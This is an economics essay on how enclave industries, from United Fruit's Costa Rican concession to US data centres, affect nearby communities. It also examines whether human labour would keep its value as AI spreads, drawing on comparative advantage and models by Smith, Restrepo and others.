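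In Costa Rica, workers' ability to leave changed how the United Fruit Company treated those who stayed. The company, an American banana exporter, held a large land concession there from 1899 to 1984. It was the only employer inside the concession and required its workers to live there. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) examines how this affected the people who lived on company land. A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, in this case of labour.

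United Fruit needed many more workers than a modern gold mine does. A typical 324-hectare company farm needed about 150 permanent workers, according to an earlier draft of the same paper (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020). The supplement to the 2022 paper reports that the company employed 4.8% of Costa Rica's labour force on average between 1912 and 1931, and 3.5% between 1946 and 1976. Its share of the country's exports was much larger, at 58% by 1950.

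United Fruit chose land that suited bananas, so comparing its land with the rest of the country would be misleading. Méndez and Van Patten instead compared the two sides of a stretch of border that the government redrew in 1904 to settle a dispute over the concession's limits. The new line was supposed to follow a river, but breaking up existing plots would have been expensive. The government therefore assigned each plot whole to one side or the other, and the border crossed back and forth over the river. Hardly anyone lived in the area at the time, and elevation, slope and temperature were much the same on both sides, so later differences between neighbours probably came from the company.

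The researchers used census data from 1973 to 2011 and counted a household as poor if it fell short in housing, sanitation, education or the capacity to earn a living. Their supplement covers 13,850 households along all the parts of the border where the terrain matched. About 45% of these households were poor, and those on former company land were 10.3 percentage points less likely to be poor than those outside it. A separate estimate put their income per head 9.6% higher. When the researchers repeated the analysis with imaginary borders two or four kilometres from the real one, the differences disappeared.

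The gap was 10.2 points in 1973 and still 9.5 points in 2011, 27 years after United Fruit stopped growing bananas in Costa Rica. In the 2020 draft's estimates for the redrawn stretch alone, 56% of the gap had closed by 2011, so how lasting the benefit was depends on the part of the border examined.

Méndez and Van Patten attribute most of the difference to what the company built. It had 62 primary schools in the country by 1955, and between 1947 and 1963 it spent 23% more per pupil than the government. It also ran hospitals, laid sewers and supplied clean water. Workers paid for part of this through a compulsory 2% wage deduction for medical care.

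Access to the schools and hospitals was mostly limited to employees and their families. This is probably one reason living standards changed so abruptly at the border, and it means a large gap is not evidence of strong links to the wider economy. If outsiders had been able to use them, living standards would have risen on both sides and the gap would have been smaller. The comparison also leaves out benefits both sides shared, such as a railway.

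Company documents show that managers spent the money to keep workers from leaving. In the early 1920s, one superintendent estimated that labourers stayed in his division for less than two months on average. They could earn good money elsewhere during the coffee harvest, and many left once they had some savings. The company's 1925 medical report recommended schools, gardens and entertainment for workers' families, and said managers must "take an interest in our people" if they hoped to keep them. Spending increased, and by 1929 a farm superintendent was reporting that the recurrent labour shortages had stopped.

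The schooling results fit this explanation. Among people who had not migrated, those on former company land were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have finished primary school, but no more likely to have finished secondary school. The company ran primary schools for its workers' children. Children were old enough to work by the time they finished primary school, and the company left secondary education largely to parents.

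Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten also checked whether United Fruit's former districts did better where workers had better alternatives, which they measured by how suitable the surrounding districts were for growing coffee. For each extra percentage point of suitability, households were 2.8 points less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011. They treat this result as only suggestive, and caution is warranted because nearby coffee land could have helped these districts directly after the company left, regardless of what it had spent there.

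Their economic model leads to a similar conclusion. In it, the company chooses how much to spend on wages and on services such as schools, and workers move if they can do better elsewhere. They estimate in the draft that United Fruit raised the welfare of Costa Ricans as a whole by 2.9%. In the model, if workers had been half as mobile, the company would have had less reason to treat them well and would have lowered national welfare by 6%.

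History supports the pessimistic half of that estimate. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten contrast Costa Rica with places where employers used forced labour, such as the colonial mines of Peru and the rubber concessions of the Congo. Those employers needed workers badly, but the workers could not leave. Studies of these systems mostly find that the operators provided few public services and the areas remained poorer long afterwards. The company's need for labour helped Costa Ricans because they were free to take another job.

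### When local links formed

Services such as United Fruit's can raise living standards on company land without creating any independent businesses. To start their own businesses, local people need to be able to sell something to the company or use what it builds. Addison and Roe (2024), in *Extractive industries*, a paper for the United Nations University's development economics institute, argue that governments give up too easily on encouraging such businesses. Once officials see a mine or gas field as an enclave, they concentrate on taxing it and neglect the businesses that could grow around it.

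Addison and Roe cite Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States as countries where mining and oil created many other businesses and jobs. These countries already had skilled workers and established companies. In most poor countries, businesses are small and informal, finance is hard to get and the power supply is unreliable. A workshop without dependable electricity can't promise to repair a pump by Friday, so the mine's managers bring in a contractor from abroad even if the workshop is cheaper. Addison and Roe therefore want governments to spend on power, training and lending to small businesses. They warn against local-content rules, which require companies to buy from domestic suppliers, if those suppliers can't compete.

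A purchasing policy made a difference in Peru, and Ghana wrote one into law in 2006. Its mining act required companies to give preference to Ghanaian products and to train Ghanaians to replace foreign staff. The number of senior Ghanaian employees rose from 1,706 in 2005 to 3,180 in 2009. The act doesn't account for all of this increase, because the gold price was rising and companies were opening new mines. The number of expatriates grew even faster over the same period, from 162 to 451.

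Infrastructure is often the easiest thing to share. Addison and Roe suggest that, at a minimum, a mine's owners can supply electricity to nearby businesses and households. This is particularly valuable in remote places, where other links to the economy are weakest. Mozambique's new gas fields, for example, are 2,000 kilometres from the capital. Roads and railways could also help farmers get their crops to market, which matters because most poor people in these countries live in the countryside. Companies have to plan for sharing before they build, since a power station designed for one mine may have no electricity to spare.

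All of this takes years. Hirschman wrote that linkage effects "need time to unfold", and Bloch and Owusu use this to argue that an industry that was once an enclave need not remain one. But time alone is not enough. African heads of state promised in 2009 to end the enclave character of mining, and Addison and Roe describe the progress 14 years later as disappointing. They also think Tanzania missed a chance to build up local businesses during the gold boom of the 1990s. Their argument rests on examples like these rather than measured effects, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how much a country would gain by getting it right.

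The time suppliers need to learn the work could be a particular problem with AI. A workshop that spends ten years learning to service mining trucks can expect mines to go on using them. If a firm takes as long to learn to label data or test software for AI companies, AI systems may take over the work before the firm has recovered the cost of training its staff.

### What would survive automation

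United Fruit had a commercial reason to build schools because it needed workers, but that reason could disappear well before it stopped needing them. Suppose a school costs a company 200 a year to run, and each worker values it as much as an extra 4 in annual pay. With 100 workers, the company can offer the school in place of 400 in wages, so it saves 200. With 40 workers, the school replaces only 160 in wages, so it is cheaper to close it and raise pay. The company therefore stops providing the school once it has fewer than 50 workers. In practice it could run a smaller school for less, but a teacher and a building cost money however few children attend.

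When coffee farms paid more, United Fruit had to offer its workers more or lose them. An operator with no workers would not face that pressure, so better opportunities elsewhere would not lead it to bring the school back. The freedom to leave, which helped Costa Ricans so much, would give people no influence over the operator, though they could still benefit by taking the other job, if there was one.

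Some spending on public health would last a little longer. United Fruit fought malaria partly because it could spread from villages to company camps, and an operator with even a few staff on site would want to protect them. But the company's doctors also suggested keeping workers away from nearby villages, which is cheaper than treating the villagers and becomes easier as the workforce shrinks.

Local purchases are more durable than jobs, because a mine without miners still needs spare parts and repairs. But automation would reduce purchases too. In the first section's example, the automated mine kept spending 10 on local purchases after cutting local wages from 15 to 3. Suppose 4 of that 10 had been spent on meals, laundry and transport for local staff. If that spending falls in proportion to wages, it drops to 0.8, and local purchases fall to 6.8. The country then retains 19.8 of the mine's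 revenue, compared with 23 in the original example and 35 before automation.

Suppliers can automate too. Unskilled workers around Yanacocha gained because the mine's suppliers needed workers, or because the suppliers' staff spent their wages in the town. If a supplier used AI and robots instead, the mine's payments would go mainly to the supplier's owners and the makers of the machines. The purchase would still count as local, but far fewer people would benefit. Addison and Roe note that robotics and information technology already reinforce mines' tendency to hire few local people and give the technical jobs to foreigners.

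Governments can still require companies to buy locally, but they would be relying on their bargaining power and no longer on the companies' need for suppliers.

Shared infrastructure is the local benefit that depends least on an enclave needing workers. A railway that takes ore to a port can also carry farmers' maize, even if the trains have no drivers, and this costs the owner little if there is room. A power station with spare capacity can also supply its neighbours at little extra cost. But if the operator can make more money by using all the electricity itself, its neighbours will have to outbid it or go without.

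## What data centres show so far

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Data centres are the part of the AI sector most like a mine, because they cost a lot to build, employ few people once they open, and send their product out of the area by cable. The United States has more than a thousand of them and publishes employment figures by county, so economists can check how much nearby residents gain.

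Most of the money spent on setting up a data centre usually goes outside the county, because it buys IT equipment and few counties make servers. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a typical large data centre costs $215.5 million to set up. Computers and other IT equipment make up 73% of that, the building 21% and the land 6%. Running it costs another $18.5 million a year, including $7.4 million for power and only $2.8 million for staff.

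### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

More than 1,300 people worked on Meta's data centre in Sarpy County, Nebraska, at the peak of construction, and running it has created more than 300 jobs, according to a trade-magazine excerpt from Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. The investment was over $2.5 billion, or roughly $8 million for each permanent job.

Sarpy did fairly well. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that some sites may employ fewer than a tenth as many people in operation as in construction. Developers' announcements often add the two figures together. Even the American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta formed, expects US data centres to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only about 697,000 permanent ones, according to CBS News. The permanent jobs would be less than half a per cent of American employment.

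### Jobs outside the building

Supporters of data centres reply that most of the jobs are outside the building. One mid-sized data centre supports 5,200 jobs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026). Large totals like this usually come from input-output models, which *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes. The models start with the people who build and run the data centre, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by all these workers' spending.

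The models can overstate job growth because they count every job as a new one. The economist Michael Hicks notes in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that they assume an unlimited supply of available workers, the same assumption that limits the multiplier formula in the first section. Suppose a data centre hires 100 people, 70 of whom leave other local jobs, and their old employers replace only 30 of them. The model counts 100 new jobs, but the county has only 60 more than before.

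Comparing counties with and without data centres is also misleading, because companies choose places that are already growing. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, the May working paper behind the magazine excerpt, Bahar and Wright (2026) studied about 770 facilities and 93 counties whose first large data centre opened between 2008 and 2024. Private employment in those counties had grown by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8% elsewhere. A standard comparison put the gain from a data centre at 15%, but much of that would probably have happened anyway.

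### How Bahar and Wright's results changed

To strip out the earlier growth, Bahar and Wright used synthetic control. They compared employment in each county with a data centre to a weighted average of employment in several counties without one, with the weights chosen to match the county's employment before the opening as closely as possible. This average estimates what employment would have been without the data centre, and any later gap is the estimated effect. After six years, total private employment was 4.2% higher than the estimate without a data centre. Employment in the information sector, which includes telecommunications and publishing as well as data processing, was 22% higher.

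Nearly all the information-sector gain was in counties with hyperscale data centres, which companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta build for their own computing. Information-sector employment rose 43% in counties with only this type, but the base was so low that the increase was about 290 jobs in the median county. Counties with only colocation centres, whose owners rent space to other companies, had no measurable gain.

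The estimate for total employment looks too high. It implies about 4,400 extra jobs in the median county, which had two large data centres. If each centre employed 125 people, the middle of the paper's range, every job inside would have come with about 17 outside. Continuing construction explains only about 700 of the 4,400. The paper cites estimates of 1.6 to 2.5 for other industries, and calculates a more believable 2.3 for the smaller counties that have only hyperscale centres.

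In August, *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) replaced these results. It covered roughly twice as many facilities and compared them with places where developers had announced 52 projects and then cancelled them. This comparison was better because those places had also attracted developers with their land, power and fibre-optic cables.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
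|---|---|---|
| Facilities | About 770 | About 1,500 |
| Comparison | Mixtures of counties without a large data centre | Places where developers cancelled a project |
| Total private employment | +4% to 5% | No estimate |
| Narrower sectors | Information +22% | Data processing +56%, telecommunications +43% |
| Wages | About +3% | No change |
| House prices | +2%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero | +2% to 5% |
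| Extra jobs in a typical county | About 4,400, including 500 in information | About 100 to 200 |

The last row exaggerates the change, because the August figure appears to cover only the sectors that Bahar and Wright measured. It is fairer to compare that figure with the 500 information jobs in May. It matters more that the wage gain disappeared. Higher incomes among people outside mining were the best evidence that the Yanacocha mine's spending had reached people nearby, and the August results show nothing similar.

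Cancelled projects are also an imperfect comparison. The August figures are too high if developers pulled out because the local economy was weakening, and too low if prosperous residents drove the developers away. With only 52 cancellations, a few unusual places could affect the result.

Bahar and Wright have also changed their explanation for why hyperscale centres do more for a county. Their May paper suggested that these centres attract local suppliers, such as companies that install fibre-optic cable. Eight days later, in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), they attributed most of the difference to internet companies that wanted to be near the computers they used. Telecommunications jobs had risen in both types of county. In the August results, those jobs rise only around hyperscale centres, which again points to suppliers.

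The May follow-up also found that job advertisements from other data-processing and cloud companies within five kilometres of a hyperscale centre nearly tripled after it opened, although this estimate comes from just 17 sites. This is evidence of a local link, but mostly between one part of the AI sector and another.

### Cities, rural counties and Texas

In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026), Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng tracked counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. They report that employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term, while wages eventually rose by 5%. The employment gain was 4.1% in metropolitan counties but negligible in less populous ones.

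Rural counties have fewer businesses that can supply a data centre. Data centre owners often employ fewer than 100 permanent staff there and bring in specialised services from outside, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* Unemployment still fell slightly in these counties. Addison and Roe described the same dependence on existing suppliers in mining.

In their May paper, Bahar and Wright found the opposite, with larger percentage gains in rural counties than in urban ones. But they defined "rural" as the half of their host counties with fewer jobs. A typical host county had around 100,000 private-sector jobs, so that half probably included many places that Yue and Zeng would call metropolitan.

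Even where data centres bring jobs, those jobs may not support many others through local spending. *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) reports on an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. The study found about 2.74 extra local jobs per megawatt of capacity after three to five years, or about 274 for a 100-megawatt centre. Most of these jobs were in transport, warehousing and professional services, with little effect on shops and restaurants. This suggests a weak consumption linkage, since local people would normally spend extra pay in shops and restaurants first.

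The most negative results come from Texas. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) followed all 254 of the state's counties from 2000 to 2024. It found a short-term rise in construction employment and a brief rise in information and professional jobs before the centres began operating, but no lasting increase. An earlier summary by Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research had left open a possible exception for large data centres. The new study found that neither large nor small ones attract a cluster of technology employers, probably because the computers that train AI systems don't need to be near their users.

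The Texas results conflict less with Bahar and Wright's August estimate than they seem to. Hicks's best estimate in his earlier analysis was 153 extra data-processing jobs per opening, which is within Bahar and Wright's range of 100 to 200. He treated it as zero because the margin of error was so wide. A study of one state covers relatively few openings, so it can easily miss an effect of this size.

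But Hicks also suspects that some of the growth in data processing jobs is only relabelling. Across the United States since 2010, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000, and many of the new jobs may be the same people doing similar work under a new industry code. In Texas, he found that losses elsewhere in the information sector offset gains in the narrow computing category. Relabelling cannot easily explain Bahar and Wright's August results, though, because telecommunications jobs grew as well.

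Yue and Zeng's larger figures are harder to reconcile with the Texas ones. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5% rise means 3,500 more jobs, far more than a data centre with 100 or even 300 staff would normally support. Part of the gain may come from other data centres that followed the first, since counties that attracted several did better. Some of it may also be growth that would have happened anyway, if the comparison counties had weaker prospects in ways the data didn't capture.

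### House prices

Alvarez and colleagues dealt with the choice of sites differently, by trying to isolate the part of each county's data-centre growth that was unrelated to how well the county was doing. They used each county's distance from a junction in the long-distance fibre-optic network and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, both of which predated the boom. They combined the first with the growth of data-centre revenue in China, and the second with its growth in other foreign countries. When demand for computing surges worldwide, a county beside a fibre junction should get more data centres than a remote one, whether or not its own economy is booming. Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines a shift from outside with each place's share of exposure to it.

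The estimates imply that doubling a county's cumulative data-centre revenue had raised total employment by about 2.7% and data-processing employment by about 23% by 2020. The estimated effect on construction employment was about 52% by 2005 but only 5% by 2020. Doubling revenue also added an estimated 12 percentage points to the rise in house prices, which averaged 109% between 1995 and 2020 across the counties with data.

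The college measure is a weakness, because well-educated cities had many other reasons to grow after 1995. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the employment effect shrank by a third and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on electricity prices almost vanished, but about three-quarters of the effect on house prices remained. In a revised version, they replaced both measures with the locations of fibre network access points and of terrain where long cable routes were cheap to build. These locations do not predict how counties fared before the boom, which makes the design more convincing. Alvarez and colleagues still find gains in employment and house prices, and they also find that public water systems withdraw more water.

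Higher house prices benefit owners, but tenants may face higher rents. Suppose rent takes a third of a tenant's income and rises by 3%, in line with house prices. If wages don't change, as in Bahar and Wright's August results, the tenant is about 1% worse off, whereas a mine that hired nobody could leave local housing costs unchanged.

### Electricity prices

The evidence on electricity is more divided. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5% after a data centre began operating, but they could test this only where a utility served a small enough area to isolate the effect. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compared whole states and found that residential prices fell by about 0.4% for each 10% increase in data-centre capacity.

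Both results are possible, because much of the cost of a power grid stays the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a grid costs 60 a year to maintain, plus 0.40 for each unit of electricity. With 100 units sold, the average price is 1.00. If a data centre buys another 20 units and the existing grid can supply them, the price falls to 0.90 because the fixed cost is spread over more units. If the extra demand requires new lines and power stations that cost another 20 a year, the price rises to about 1.07. Neighbours can still pay less than before if the data centre's owner covers that 20, and communities now bargain over this, among other things.

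Some grids seem to be running out of spare capacity. Bahar and Wright cite PJM, a grid that supplies 65 million people in 13 states. Its power supply costs rose by $12.5 billion in one year, to $14.7 billion. Data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, or about $125 for each person in the region. Households may not pay all of that, but people can face the cost even if they live hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre and gain nothing from its jobs or taxes.

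### Jobs taken from other places

Employment gains in one county may come at the expense of another. Bahar and Wright tested for this in May by looking at employment in counties neighbouring those with hyperscale centres. It rose by 1.1% to 1.4% in the first three years and was back to normal by the sixth, so the new data centres do not seem to have drawn workers away from neighbouring counties. The test could not detect workers who came from further away.

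The August comparison has a similar limit. It estimates what a place gains by getting a data centre instead of losing it, but a company that cancels in one county may build in another. The country as a whole could then gain much less than the winning county does, or nothing.

Tax breaks for data centres are therefore a doubtful bargain for the public. Hirschman expected governments to find isolated industries easy to tax, but Hicks and colleagues cite a projection that Texas's incentives for data centres will cost $9 billion by 2030. Bahar and Wright calculate that incentives cover only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centres, where companies choose sites for their power, land and fibre. Much of the incentive money in these counties probably goes to companies that would have built there anyway. In counties with colocation centres, incentives cover 62%, so they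 may well change where companies build, but these centres bring fewer jobs.

### Older data centres and the AI boom

Most of the evidence comes from before the largest AI facilities opened. The MIT data end in 2023, Alvarez and colleagues' main estimates in 2020, and both the Texas data and Bahar and Wright's data in 2024. Many of the buildings they cover stored files and ran websites. At 2.74 jobs per megawatt, a 1,000-megawatt AI campus would bring 2,740 jobs, but the number of guards and technicians may not grow in proportion to a campus's size.

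Nationally, data centre staffing appears to have grown more slowly than power use. Employment rose by more than 60% between 2016 and 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025). Alvarez and colleagues cite government figures showing that data centres' electricity use tripled between 2014 and 2023. The periods don't match exactly, but the trend is similar to that in Ghana's gold mines, where output per worker doubled. Unlike those mines, data centres were still adding workers overall.

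### What a building can reveal about the AI sector

A data centre can have few ties to its county even if the AI sector as a whole employs many people. Equipment makes up 73% of the initial cost, and some of that money pays the people who design chips and assemble servers. The programmers and sales staff whose work depends on the building may live in another state. Their pay is leakage from the county's economy, but it is also evidence that the sector still needs human labour.

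Conversely, a county might have ten years of well-paid construction work while the AI running in its data centres replaced bookkeepers across the country. The county studies would largely miss those losses because they compare counties with and without data centres. Companies can buy the same AI service anywhere, so bookkeepers would lose work in both groups of counties, and most of the loss would cancel out in the comparison.

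## Whether people would still have work worth selling

If AI took over bookkeeping everywhere, the bookkeepers' prospects would depend on what other work they could sell. The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would, even if that partner is better at making everything. By this logic, people would still have something to sell even if AI could do every job better than they could, but that would not guarantee them any particular level of pay.

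### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour a person can produce either 1 report or 4 meals, and AI running on one chip can produce either 20 reports or 10 meals. The AI is better at both. But in the time the AI takes to cook one meal, it could write 2 reports, while a person could write only a quarter of a report in the time they take to cook one. If the person and the AI's owner trade one meal for one report, the person can cook 4 meals in an hour and swap them for 4 reports, instead of writing 1. The owner gets 4 meals for 4 reports, instead of giving up 8 reports to have the AI cook them.

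Chip owners and cooks both gain from trading at any price between a quarter of a report and 2 reports per meal. While chips are scarce, owners use them all for reports and people do the cooking. Extra chips then help the cooks, because owners have more reports to offer for the same number of meals, which raises the price of a meal. The price stops rising at 2 reports, because above that owners would do better to switch some chips to cooking. From then on, a cook earns 8 reports an hour, enough to buy 4 meals, however many chips there are.

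The table starts at that point, with 100 people and 40 chips, and changes one thing at a time. It assumes that owners always use some chips for each job.

| | Price of a meal, in reports | Hourly wage, in reports | Hourly wage, in meals | Workers' share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 100 times as many chips | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1% |
| AI 10 times better at both jobs | 2 | 8 | 4 | 9% |
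| AI 10 times better at reports only | 20 | 80 | 4 | 50% |
| AI 10 times better at cooking only | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 11% |

Everyone keeps working in all five cases, and nobody's wage buys less food. But workers gain substantially only when AI improves at the job they don't do. When it improves at cooking, meals become so cheap that people go back to writing reports, and their wage buys 1 report instead of 8. When AI becomes more plentiful, or better at everything, their wage stays the same and the chip owners receive all the extra income.

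### Noah Smith and the scarcity of compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything, as long as something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people. The main limit he proposes is compute, the computing capacity AI systems run on.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value if the AI works as a doctor for an hour, and $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

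The result depends on the compute for an appointment being worth $2,000 in its next most valuable use. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that this use is worth only $900. An AI appointment, worth $1,000 to the patient, then costs $900 and leaves them $100 better off. A human appointment is worth $200, so the doctor can charge at most $100 before the patient does better with the AI. If the alternative use is worth $800, the doctor can't charge anything and has to look for other work.

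Smith doesn't expect the value of compute to fall like this. He thinks that more AI would make society richer, that a richer society would want more from AI, and that the price of its best uses would keep rising. The record so far is mixed. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell described Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. Patel replied that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the world had far more compute. This supports Smith's view, but demand for AI was growing unusually fast during that period.

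In the long run it matters more whether owners can turn other resources into compute. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman asked why someone who cared only about increasing wealth would spend land and energy on keeping people alive when they could use them to build more chip factories. Smith agreed that his own argument fails if energy can be turned into compute cheaply and without limit. He doubted that it could, citing Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that companies could build more factories of the previous generation, and Smith accepted this.

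They ended up agreeing on most of it. People would have plenty of work if natural limits or government caps on data centres' electricity use restricted the supply of AI. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he put this condition at the top and called for some legal limit on the land and energy data centres use.

### Employed, but on what wage?

A secure comparative advantage determines which job a person should do, but that job can still pay too little to live on. The cook in the worked example could always earn enough for 4 meals an hour, but that was because cooking required only time.

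Suppose instead that she cooks 4 meals an hour and has to give up 1 of them to rent a kitchen, which leaves her 3. If the owners of AI want the same kitchens and bid the rent up to 3.5 meals, she keeps half a meal an hour, and she would earn no more by writing reports. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking and can still find work, but she can't live on what she earns. Land and some sources of energy are fixed factors, meaning that investment cannot easily increase their supply, and competition for them could in principle push wages below subsistence.

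Smith gives two precedents. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. Historians also think that growing crops for export worsened a late nineteenth-century famine that killed millions in India. Smith expects most governments to step in before AI causes anything similar.

Horses are the best-known warning. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. According to Smith, this happened because stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, and both had become more profitable to use for something else. Smith says food wasn't the problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

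People differ from horses in ways that should help them. Engines outperformed horses by a similar margin at nearly everything horses did, whereas AI's lead over people varies greatly from task to task, which leaves more room for trade. People can also use new technology to produce more, as farmers did with tractors and horses could not. Finally, people own the machines. Mechanisation made people richer, and they spent little of the extra money on anything horses could provide, but the owners of AI might spend much of theirs on things other people can provide.

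These differences make complete obsolescence less likely, but they don't settle what people would earn. AI's uneven lead helps people produce more, but their pay can still fall if AI makes their product cheap enough. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, while starting another copy of an AI system takes only minutes, so wherever AI is even slightly cheaper, its owners can add copies until it has taken over the task. Owning the machines helps only the owners, and somebody with no shares and nothing the owners want to buy would be much closer to the horse's position.

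### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

To work out what AGI would do to wages, Restrepo assumes that either people or computers can do any task:

work done = human labour + (compute used / α)

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every task, where α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour at that task. With AGI, people could automate everything, though doing so may not be worthwhile. Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

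Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so output can't keep rising unless people or computers do more of it, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, running supply chains and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without any more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design and customer support as examples, and thinks academic economics may be supplementary too.

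Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, which is the work that growth depends on. If some of it were left to people alone, their limited numbers would hold back growth, and the price of that work would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. People might still do some bottleneck work alongside computers, and they might keep some supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, entirely to themselves.

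From then on, nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to do the same work with compute:

wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

In the worked example, computers need 0.4 of a chip-hour to cook the 4 meals that a person cooks in an hour. A chip-hour is worth 20 reports, so the person's hourly wage is 8 reports. In supplementary work that computers leave to people, wages are lower than this formula gives, because somebody would automate the work if they were higher.

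Because each worker's pay is limited in this way, so is the labour share:

labour share ≤ compute needed to replace all workers / (that amount + all actual compute)

As compute grows, this fraction approaches zero, even though wages don't fall. In the table above, the workers' share drops to 1% while their wage stays at 8 reports.

Workers' share of income could take a long time to become small. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even on the lower estimate for the brain, those computers would match only about 100,000 people. Compute would have to grow roughly 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, and workers would still receive up to half of all income at that point. The comparison is crude because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job,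 and the estimate for the world's computers dates from 2023.

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He reasons that some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they would be better off there, competition would lead them to do so, so their combined wages elsewhere can't be lower than before.

This result is about the total, so many workers could lose while others gained more. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the AGI-free zone would have to outbid AI companies for them, as the cook had to for her kitchen. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he adds, wages and income from land combined would still rise. That would help a farmer who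 owns land much more than a tenant.

Wages could also fall suddenly along the way. If a shortage of compute limits automation, computers take over an occupation's easiest tasks first and pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do all the work, pay can stay high until AI can do the last task in the occupation, and then drop at once. High wages today are therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe. Smith cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages also collapse suddenly, though not completely.

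### Checking AI's work

Checking AI's work is one kind of human work that might last. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls as compute and data grow, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time, which doesn't grow. They argue that this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that wrote short pieces of code, since users can judge the output in seconds. When AI takes on long projects, checking becomes the bottleneck, and people who can vouch for the results and accept liability for them should be well paid.

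How much people could earn by checking AI's work depends on how often AI gets things wrong. If it makes a mistake in 5% of company accounts and each mistake costs $1,000, a check that catches every error is worth up to $50 per company. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the check is worth up to $1. The law might still create jobs by requiring a human to sign the accounts.

Catalini and colleagues also doubt that people supervising AI is a stable arrangement. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of people who will later be able to check AI's work, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". A firm that replaces ten junior bookkeepers with AI and keeps one senior accountant to sign off the books has removed the jobs in which her successor would have trained. Experts also help to replace themselves when their corrections become training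 data. Companies are tempted to skip the checking or leave it to another AI system, which may miss the same errors as the first.

These predictions come from a theoretical model, and they suggest that checking is more likely to provide work for a limited number of experts than for most of the workforce.

### Goods people want because a person made them

Restrepo considers the objection that some jobs need a human touch. He answers that enough compute could make up for its absence, for instance with an AI therapist that knew its patient perfectly and never got tired. Alex Imas, an economist who works on AGI at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He argues that people often want a good partly because a person made or provided it. No amount of compute can supply that, so the limit on wages in Restrepo's model wouldn't apply.

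Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and he includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality. He expects it to grow because people shift their spending toward such services as they get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, and households spent much of the money they no longer needed for food on services. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks decided that its years of automating coffee-making had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

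Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. They varied how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% if AI was involved. However, people buy art prints partly for their rarity, and a patient choosing a nurse may care about very different things.

Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor households today leaves out goods that don't exist yet. In the interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting how people would spend their money in an age of machines. Knowing only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, the Mongolian might have expected people to tire of the first three and spend nearly everything on singers. But people invented other things to buy, and the share of spending on singers stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same with AI,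 which he thinks will create many new machine-made products.

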